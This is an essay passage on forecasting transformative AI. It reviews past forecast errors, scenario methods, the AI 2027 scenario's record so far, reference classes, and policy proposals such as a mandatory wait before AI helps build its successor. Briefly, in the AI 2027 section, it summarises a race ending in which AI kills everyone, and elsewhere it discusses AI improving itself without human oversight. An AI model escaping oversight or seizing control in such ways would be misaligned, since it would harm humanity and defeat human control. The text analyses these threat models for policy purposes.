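The errors look quite different for each of the five questions that a forecast of a transition has to answer:

- **Whether.** Forecasters mostly expected AI to pass the tests they were asked about eventually, and it did. Whether AI will transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is still open.
- **When.** This is where the large errors are. The surveys, Cotra's model and the tournament all gave dates that were too late or probabilities that were too low.
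- **Where and who.** These forecasts rarely asked. The Epoch index suggests that "the same as now" would have been a good answer for the country and a decent one for the company. Between September 2024 and June 2026, American companies set all 13 records, and OpenAI set ten of them. The best Chinese model of July 2026, Kimi K3, scored 157, which an American model had passed in March.
- **What technical form.** Cotra was right that larger neural networks trained with far more computing power would drive progress. The model had no place for reasoning models, which became the most important change of 2024.
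- **What social effects.** There are few scored forecasts, and the best-known ones expected too much. The programmers in METR's experiment were too optimistic, and so were the economists and AI experts who forecast its result, who expected time savings of nearly 40%. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists expected too much as well.

Since 2016, forecasts of AI capabilities have therefore mostly predicted progress later than it came. This is weak evidence for moving every date earlier, because the errors come from a single period and largely from a single cause, the unexpected success of large language models. Simon and Newell's successors in the 1960s could have moved their dates later and been right for decades. Someone who already expects fast progress can also overshoot, as with the eight-hour horizon that was forecast for August 2025 but didn't arrive then.

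The social effects are harder to judge. So far, AI has become capable sooner than forecasters expected, while its practical effects have come later than some of them expected. This fits the history of electricity and Wise's findings on much older predictions. But one experiment and a famous remark about radiology are far too little evidence to show how much worse forecasts of AI's effects have been. The tournament's questions about employment and software's share of the American economy, which close in 2030, will be a much better test.

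### Measured inputs and feedback

AI should arguably be easier to forecast than steam was. In 1700 nobody knew what an industrial revolution would need, or how much of it was available. AI companies publish plans for data centres years ahead, and researchers can count chips and estimate how much computation each model used. Companies are also trying to build transformative AI, whereas the bacteria in Lenski's flasks could not aim to evolve the ability to use citrate. Popper's argument about future knowledge also has less force if people already have the main idea needed to build transformative AI.

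These forecasts were more accurate for the inputs that are easiest to measure than for progress that depends more on new ideas. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices well, but the big error was in algorithmic progress. The change of pace in September 2024 also came from a new idea, and could not have been predicted from the earlier Epoch trend. Knowing that people are pursuing a goal helps somewhat in predicting that they will reach it, but Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build machines that could hold a conversation and missed by three decades.

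If AI speeds up AI research, even the measured trends could become unreliable. Suppose research speed doubles each time the field makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. On METR's estimate, the last such step took one year. The next would take six months, the one after that three, and infinitely many further steps would fit within twelve months. Cotra gets a similar result, superintelligence within a year, from what the article calls a naive extrapolation. Von Foerster's population curve has the same shape, and it failed soon after people started to have fewer children.

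AI research could also run into limits. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. Experiments still need chips, and METR found no sign that the supply of training compute was growing faster. If these limits are strong, the pace could settle at around double or fall back. Nobody outside the companies can measure how strong these limits are, because Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard this is to judge even with access. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, although Anthropic's report concluded otherwise.

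The claim about measured inputs is therefore most convincing for forecasts of about a year and for things that people can count. Over longer periods, the feedback argument is strong enough that forecasters should allow for much faster progress than the trend, but not strong enough that they should forecast an explosion instead. Scores on the Epoch index will soon make it easier to tell which is happening. Starting from Fable 5.2's score, the old rate of 14 points a year leads to about 188 by November 2027, and twice that rate leads to about 202. A compounding speed-up would lead to an even higher score, provided the benchmarks can still distinguish between the best models by then.

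## Using scenarios to reason about transformative AI

It is hard for a government to plan around a date for transformative AI alone, because it also needs to know who might build the technology and how it could affect jobs or national security. A scenario can cover all of this together, since it is a connected account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. However, presenting events as a connected story also makes it easy for people to believe a scenario more than they should.

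### What scenarios are for

Some scenarios are forecasts. They describe the course of events their writers consider most likely, in enough detail for others to check later. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about AI, is one example.

Other writers produce several contrasting futures. The oil company Shell made this method famous in the early 1970s, when the planner Pierre Wack and his team showed managers futures in which oil-exporting countries held back supply and prices jumped. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and by Wack's account Shell reacted faster than its rivals. Wack is not a neutral source, however, and nobody has counted the Shell scenarios that prepared managers for things that never happened. Still, his rule of separating what is already on its way from what is still open is useful. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges makes a flood downstream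 nearly certain days before it arrives.

In 2023, the economist Anton Korinek similarly described three scenarios for AI. In the first, AI affects the economy much as earlier technologies did. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, arrives within twenty years, and in the third it arrives within five. The economy grows much faster in both AGI scenarios, but wages eventually collapse.

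A scenario can also be a stress test. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested whether the country's 19 largest banks could survive a recession deeper than most forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The test was useful whether or not that recession came. Korinek's scenarios can be used the same way. The US federal government gets about four fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, which come mostly from wages, so a collapse in wages would leave it short of money just as more people needed help.

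Finally, a scenario can be a proposal. In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress, it describes what its authors want to happen, not what they expect, so scoring it as a forecast would make no sense.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

If a scenario has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Adding a sixth such step lowers this to about 26%, but it often makes the story more convincing because it explains how the other steps fit together.

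In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable. They tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension. Students made the same mistake when they judged a flood that drowned more than a thousand people somewhere in North America to be less likely than such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

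Rewording a question can reduce this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. Forecasters could similarly imagine a hundred possible futures and count how many contain each event.

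*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a related problem with sets of scenarios. In the early 1990s, when Quebec was considering independence, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely Canada was to stay together or break up. After working through more detailed versions of each future, they gave many of them a higher probability, and the total came to well over 100%, although only one of them could happen. The effect was strongest among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes had been the better forecasters in his main study, but their open-mindedness made it easier for them to believe each scenario.

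The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, since they gave more weight to a break-up that didn't happen. This is weak evidence by itself, because Quebec voted to stay in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%. The totals above 100% are better evidence, because they would have been wrong whatever the outcome.

Breaking a possibility into parts seems to be enough to inflate estimates of its probability. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, one group of Stanford students put the chance that a random American death had natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. A forecaster can partly correct for this by scaling the probabilities to add up to 100%, so that three futures at 60%, 50% and 40% become 40%, 33% and 27%, but this doesn't help if the future that happens isn't on the list.

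### When multiplying gives too low an answer

People who know about this error can make the opposite one. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Trump would have about a 2% chance of winning. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was too low, but the method is clearly flawed because the chances aren't independent. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

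In the five-step story, suppose there is a 50% chance that conditions are good, in which case each step has a 95% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that they are bad, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is ½ × (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵), or 44%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

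The most ambitious use of multiplication in AI forecasting is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered it in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. "Transformative" here means that AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and is already doing so on a large scale. They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the others above it had succeeded:

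| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't delay it | 90% |
| War doesn't delay it | 70% |
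| Pandemics don't delay it | 90% |
| Depressions don't delay it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs could mislead if they overlooked other routes to the same result or failed to adjust each probability for the success of earlier steps. They think they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today.

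But several of their numbers depend on the same guess about how much computation the human brain does. They take the brain as their best guide and estimate that it does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match it. If Carlsmith is right, running costs and the supply of chips are much less of an obstacle.

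Two other steps, fast learning and robots, may not be necessary. A company can train an AI slowly and then copy it a million times, which it can't do with a human who took decades to train. And AI that did only office and laboratory work could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, because that definition depends on effects. Dropping these two steps and raising the running-cost step from 16% to 60% gives about 6%, sixteen times the original answer. That is still below the judges' range, so the calculation does show that AGI, strictly defined, needs many things to go right, but it doesn't justify a forecast as precise or as confident as 0.4%.

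### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2027 its systems do all of its coding, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

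Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he published a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.) For the new scenario, the team used trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, then discarded the first complete draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome.

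Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their median dates were later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but a prediction of 2027 has an 85% chance of being wrong.

Their dates have moved in both directions since. Eli Lifland, a co-author, originally had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than the best engineers. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented this as a retreat. In April both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Their dates barely changed in August, then moved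 earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic. Older and newer dates can't be compared exactly, because all the forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and not all the earlier ones did. Forecasters can reasonably change direction, since anyone who could predict their own next move should already have made it. But Lifland's median moved about two years later and then a year and a half earlier within about twelve months, which suggests that nobody should rely heavily on the exact date.

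### How the scenario compares with events so far

By December 2026, people could check many of the scenario's claims about 2025 and 2026. The table draws on reviews by the scenario's own team in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It also uses an outside check by MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026).

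| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value the leader at $500 billion in June 2025 | This happened in October |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
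| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | They were about four months behind |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | There was no sign of this |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It did not |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | They did not |

Most of the claims about the technology and the companies were close to correct, but those about governments, markets and the public were less accurate. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the promised productivity gains had not appeared either. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would have expected that.

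The authors also estimated the overall pace of events, which they put at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and 70–90% in August. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because they dropped some old predictions from the second, including one about fixing software bugs that had been among the worst misses. The score for a single prediction can also depend on which version of the forecast is used. Progress on coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. An independent tracker by Johannes Haus, a consultant, put the pace on 66 claims at about 70% until late 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which Kokotajlo now thinks puts that part of the scenario about five months ahead of schedule.

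The average speed at which events follow a scenario is useful if the whole scenario is running early or late. It is misleading if the technology follows the scenario but society does not. If one predicted event happens a year early and another a year late, the average error is zero even though both dates were wrong.

Comparing individual scenes with the news has a different weakness, because it is easy to count loose resemblances as matches. In the scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability arose the same way. It had found thousands of serious security flaws, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to it. That match is impressive, but FutureSearch also compares a scene in which OpenBrain sidelines people who sympathise with AI safety to the Pentagon's attempt to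 blacklist Anthropic. These events have little in common beyond politics and safety. Readers were similarly generous to Erasmus Darwin's steam-powered air force. The remedy in both cases is to count the scenes that never happened as well.

### What the critics got right

The linguist Emily Bender called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". These are fair descriptions of the format, but they don't identify a mistake. A forecast written as a story can still be checked, and this one contains more checkable claims than most academic forecasts of AI.

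A more specific criticism concerns the curve behind the dates. Some versions of the authors' model assumed that each doubling of the length of task AI can do would take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time:

| Doublings | Time if every doubling takes five months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 20 months |
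| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 15 | 75 months | 40 months |
| No limit | Never | 50 months |

On the schedule with shrinking doubling times, a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 32 about how long a task AI must manage (15 doublings instead of 10), and the date would move by only seven months. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve, as it did in von Foerster's population forecast. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, its authors replied that they also gave some weight to ordinary exponential growth and had formed their views before METR published its graph. That makes their forecast less dependent on one curve, but they didn't explain in the reply why the faster curve deserved so much weight. They have since preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which depends less on this assumption.

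FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters had worked with the *AI 2027* team, expected the superhuman coder later than the scenario did. They forecast 2032 because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government interference. A year later they had moved their forecast only to 2031, though they found the parallels between the scenario and real events unnerving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had expected slower progress than happened, and only the heads of AI companies had generally expected faster. *AI 2027* also expected faster progress than happened, but it was more accurate about AI's abilities than most forecasts that looked more cautious.

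None of this makes the ending likely. The claims checked so far come from the early part of the story, where existing trends were a good guide, while the later part depends on many further steps. Newsroom America reports that the Forecasting Research Institute gives a 6% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Instead of writing a story forwards, a forecaster can look for past cases like AI and ask how they went. The answer depends heavily on which cases count. Assume that large changes arrive at a constant average rate, and ask how likely another is in the next 25 years:

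| Reference class | Cases | Period | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes as large as farming or industry, since modern humans appeared | 2 | 300,000 years | 0.02% |
| Changes that large since farming began | 1 | 10,000 years | 0.25% |
| The economy-wide changes since 1770 that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list | 5 | 256 years | 39% |

The highest figure is about two thousand times the lowest, and none of the figures in the table use information about AI. The last row also includes changes like electricity, which are too small to meet Karnofsky's definition. In 2021 Tom Davidson tried a different reference class, the ambitious goals that scientists have seriously pursued, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. This class at least accounts for people trying to build AGI.

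People draw different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Kishtainy uses it to argue that AI's full effects will take time. *Explosive growth from substitution* uses it as an example of growth exploding, since British wages rose more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the 200 years before. Both are right about the history, because Britain's early growth was slow by modern standards but very fast compared with the centuries before. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as a guide to AI therefore has to say whether they expect AI to produce the same growth rate or to multiply growth by the same factor. The second would put growth far above today's 3%.

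People also disagree about how the Industrial Revolution affected workers. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) disputes the common view that workers waited more than half a century to benefit. The blog Jabberwocking objects to using the Industrial Revolution as reassurance at all, because there has been only one and its machines mostly replaced muscle power. Workers could move to jobs that needed their minds, but such a move wouldn't help if AI can do those jobs too.

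This last objection suggests that forecasters would use history better by giving weight to two reference classes. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, notes that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually, but argues that if AI ends up replacing human labour in most fields, the closest parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Forecasters don't yet know whether AI will replace labour that widely, so they should shift the weight between the two classes as evidence arrives.

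*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons, its effect on work to that of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers and the internet. The paper proposes five tests for whether AI is breaking with the past, such as whether simple trends stop predicting performance, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, and whether shortages of chips and energy stop limiting it. Some of the tests are vague, but they let people use observations, not just analogies, to judge whether AI is different. So far AI has sped up AI research, but people still oversee that research and chips are still scarce.

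### What could someone have done in 1750?

Even a correct forecast may be useless. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel imagined someone in 1750 who knew industrialisation was coming and wanted it to make the world better in 2000. Garfinkel couldn't see what that person should have done.

They would have had few ways to influence it. James Watt was 14, and there were no cotton-spinning companies to lobby. Nobody could have known about some of the consequences, either. Scientists didn't work out the physics of how burning coal would warm the climate until the nineteenth century.

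A person who also knew that cotton would lead industrialisation might have guessed that the mills would need enormous amounts of raw cotton and that planters would use slaves to grow it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Organised campaigning against slavery began in Britain only in the 1780s, so starting a campaign decades earlier could have made a difference. But this would have required forecasting the form and effects of industrialisation, which people found hardest to predict. Slavery was also worth opposing even if the mills never came.

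David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can still change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is expensive. Pólya's urn has the same property, since the first ball drawn has the largest effect on the final share, and the person drawing it knows the least about what that share will be.

Foresight is more feasible for AI than it was for cotton. A few companies build the most capable systems, and governments know who they are. Companies can also test a model for hacking skill before they release it, so people already know some of the dangers. Garfinkel's question is still a serious problem for anyone trying to improve the world centuries from now, but it is a much smaller problem for someone trying to prevent an accident in the next five years.

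### Plans that don't rely on one forecast

One response to uncertainty is to look for a plan that does fairly well in every plausible scenario. Suppose a government can spend its money on retraining courses, which suit slow change, or on emergency payments for millions of people, which suit fast change. It can also run smaller courses and build a payment system that it switches on only if unemployment jumps. The scores here are invented:

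| Plan | Score if change is slow | Score if change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 10 | 0 |
| Emergency payments only | 2 | 10 |
| Smaller courses and a payment system in reserve | 8 | 7 |

In each scenario, one of the other plans scores higher than the mixed plan. But if *p* is the chance of fast change, the mixed plan's expected score is 8 − *p*, compared with 10 − 10*p* for retraining and 2 + 8*p* for payments, so it has the highest expected score when *p* is between about 22% and 67%. Forecasters with very different views could therefore agree on the mixed plan without settling whether *p* is 30% or 60%.

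The payment system held in reserve is also an example of a plan tied to a signal, in which the government decides in advance what to watch for and what to do if it appears. This only works if the signal comes early enough. If a law takes two years to pass and the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, that length grows 64-fold between the decision to act and the law taking effect. Much of the preparation therefore has to happen before the signal.

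Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used both approaches. In June 2026, he argued that governments had been right to start by making companies disclose information, and that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a way to control the overall pace.

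The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The law would require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

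A fixed 14-day wait for each new model would slow development little if progress is slow and a lot if it is fast, which is useful when we don't know how fast AI will improve. If a company needs 70 days for each model, the wait lengthens the cycle by a fifth. If AI cuts the work to seven days, the wait triples the cycle to 21 days. The wait also rules out the runaway case in which infinitely many steps fit into a year, because no step can take less than 14 days. But each step could still be large, and a company that ignored the rule would gain an advantage over those that followed it.

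On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each step up. This is closer to a pure signal-based plan, since the trigger is what AI can do and not a date. It should work equally well whether the next step takes six months or six years, provided companies can measure it.

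Measurement is the weak point, because companies would have a reason to choose tests that make their models look less capable. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether one threshold had been crossed. Signals can also disappear from public view. MIT Technology Review warned that companies may stop releasing their best models if those models become more valuable as research tools than as products. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside companies deals with this problem better than any public benchmark could.

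### Does uncertainty justify waiting?

People can use wide uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. If AGI could come in two years or in forty, a politician can always say it is too early to act, and a company can ask for more research whenever someone suggests a rule. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by stressing what scientists didn't yet know. Scenarios can make this worse, because people who are given four very different futures can pick the one that suits them.

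But waiting is also a decision, and uncertainty supports it only if the best action changes within the range of plausible probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 million. The precaution is worth taking if the disaster is more than 2% likely, so someone who says 5% and someone who says 50% should both take it. If the precaution costs $20 million, the threshold is 40%, and the two should disagree about whether to take it, which better forecasts could help to settle.

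Measures that require little effort, such as reporting accidents and testing for dangerous skills, pass this test under almost any forecast. Stopping AI development would have much greater downsides, because it would delay new medicines and might let a less careful country take the lead. Amodei rejects a halt partly for these reasons. Someone who believed that disaster was likely, or that a halt could work in every country, would disagree.

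Waiting is easiest to defend when more information will arrive soon and acting later will still work. Both conditions roughly held for electricity, which took decades to spread through factories, but they hold less clearly for AI research inside companies, where the important change could happen in months and without public notice. Anyone who says it is too early to act should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their mind, and show that there would still be time to act once it appeared.
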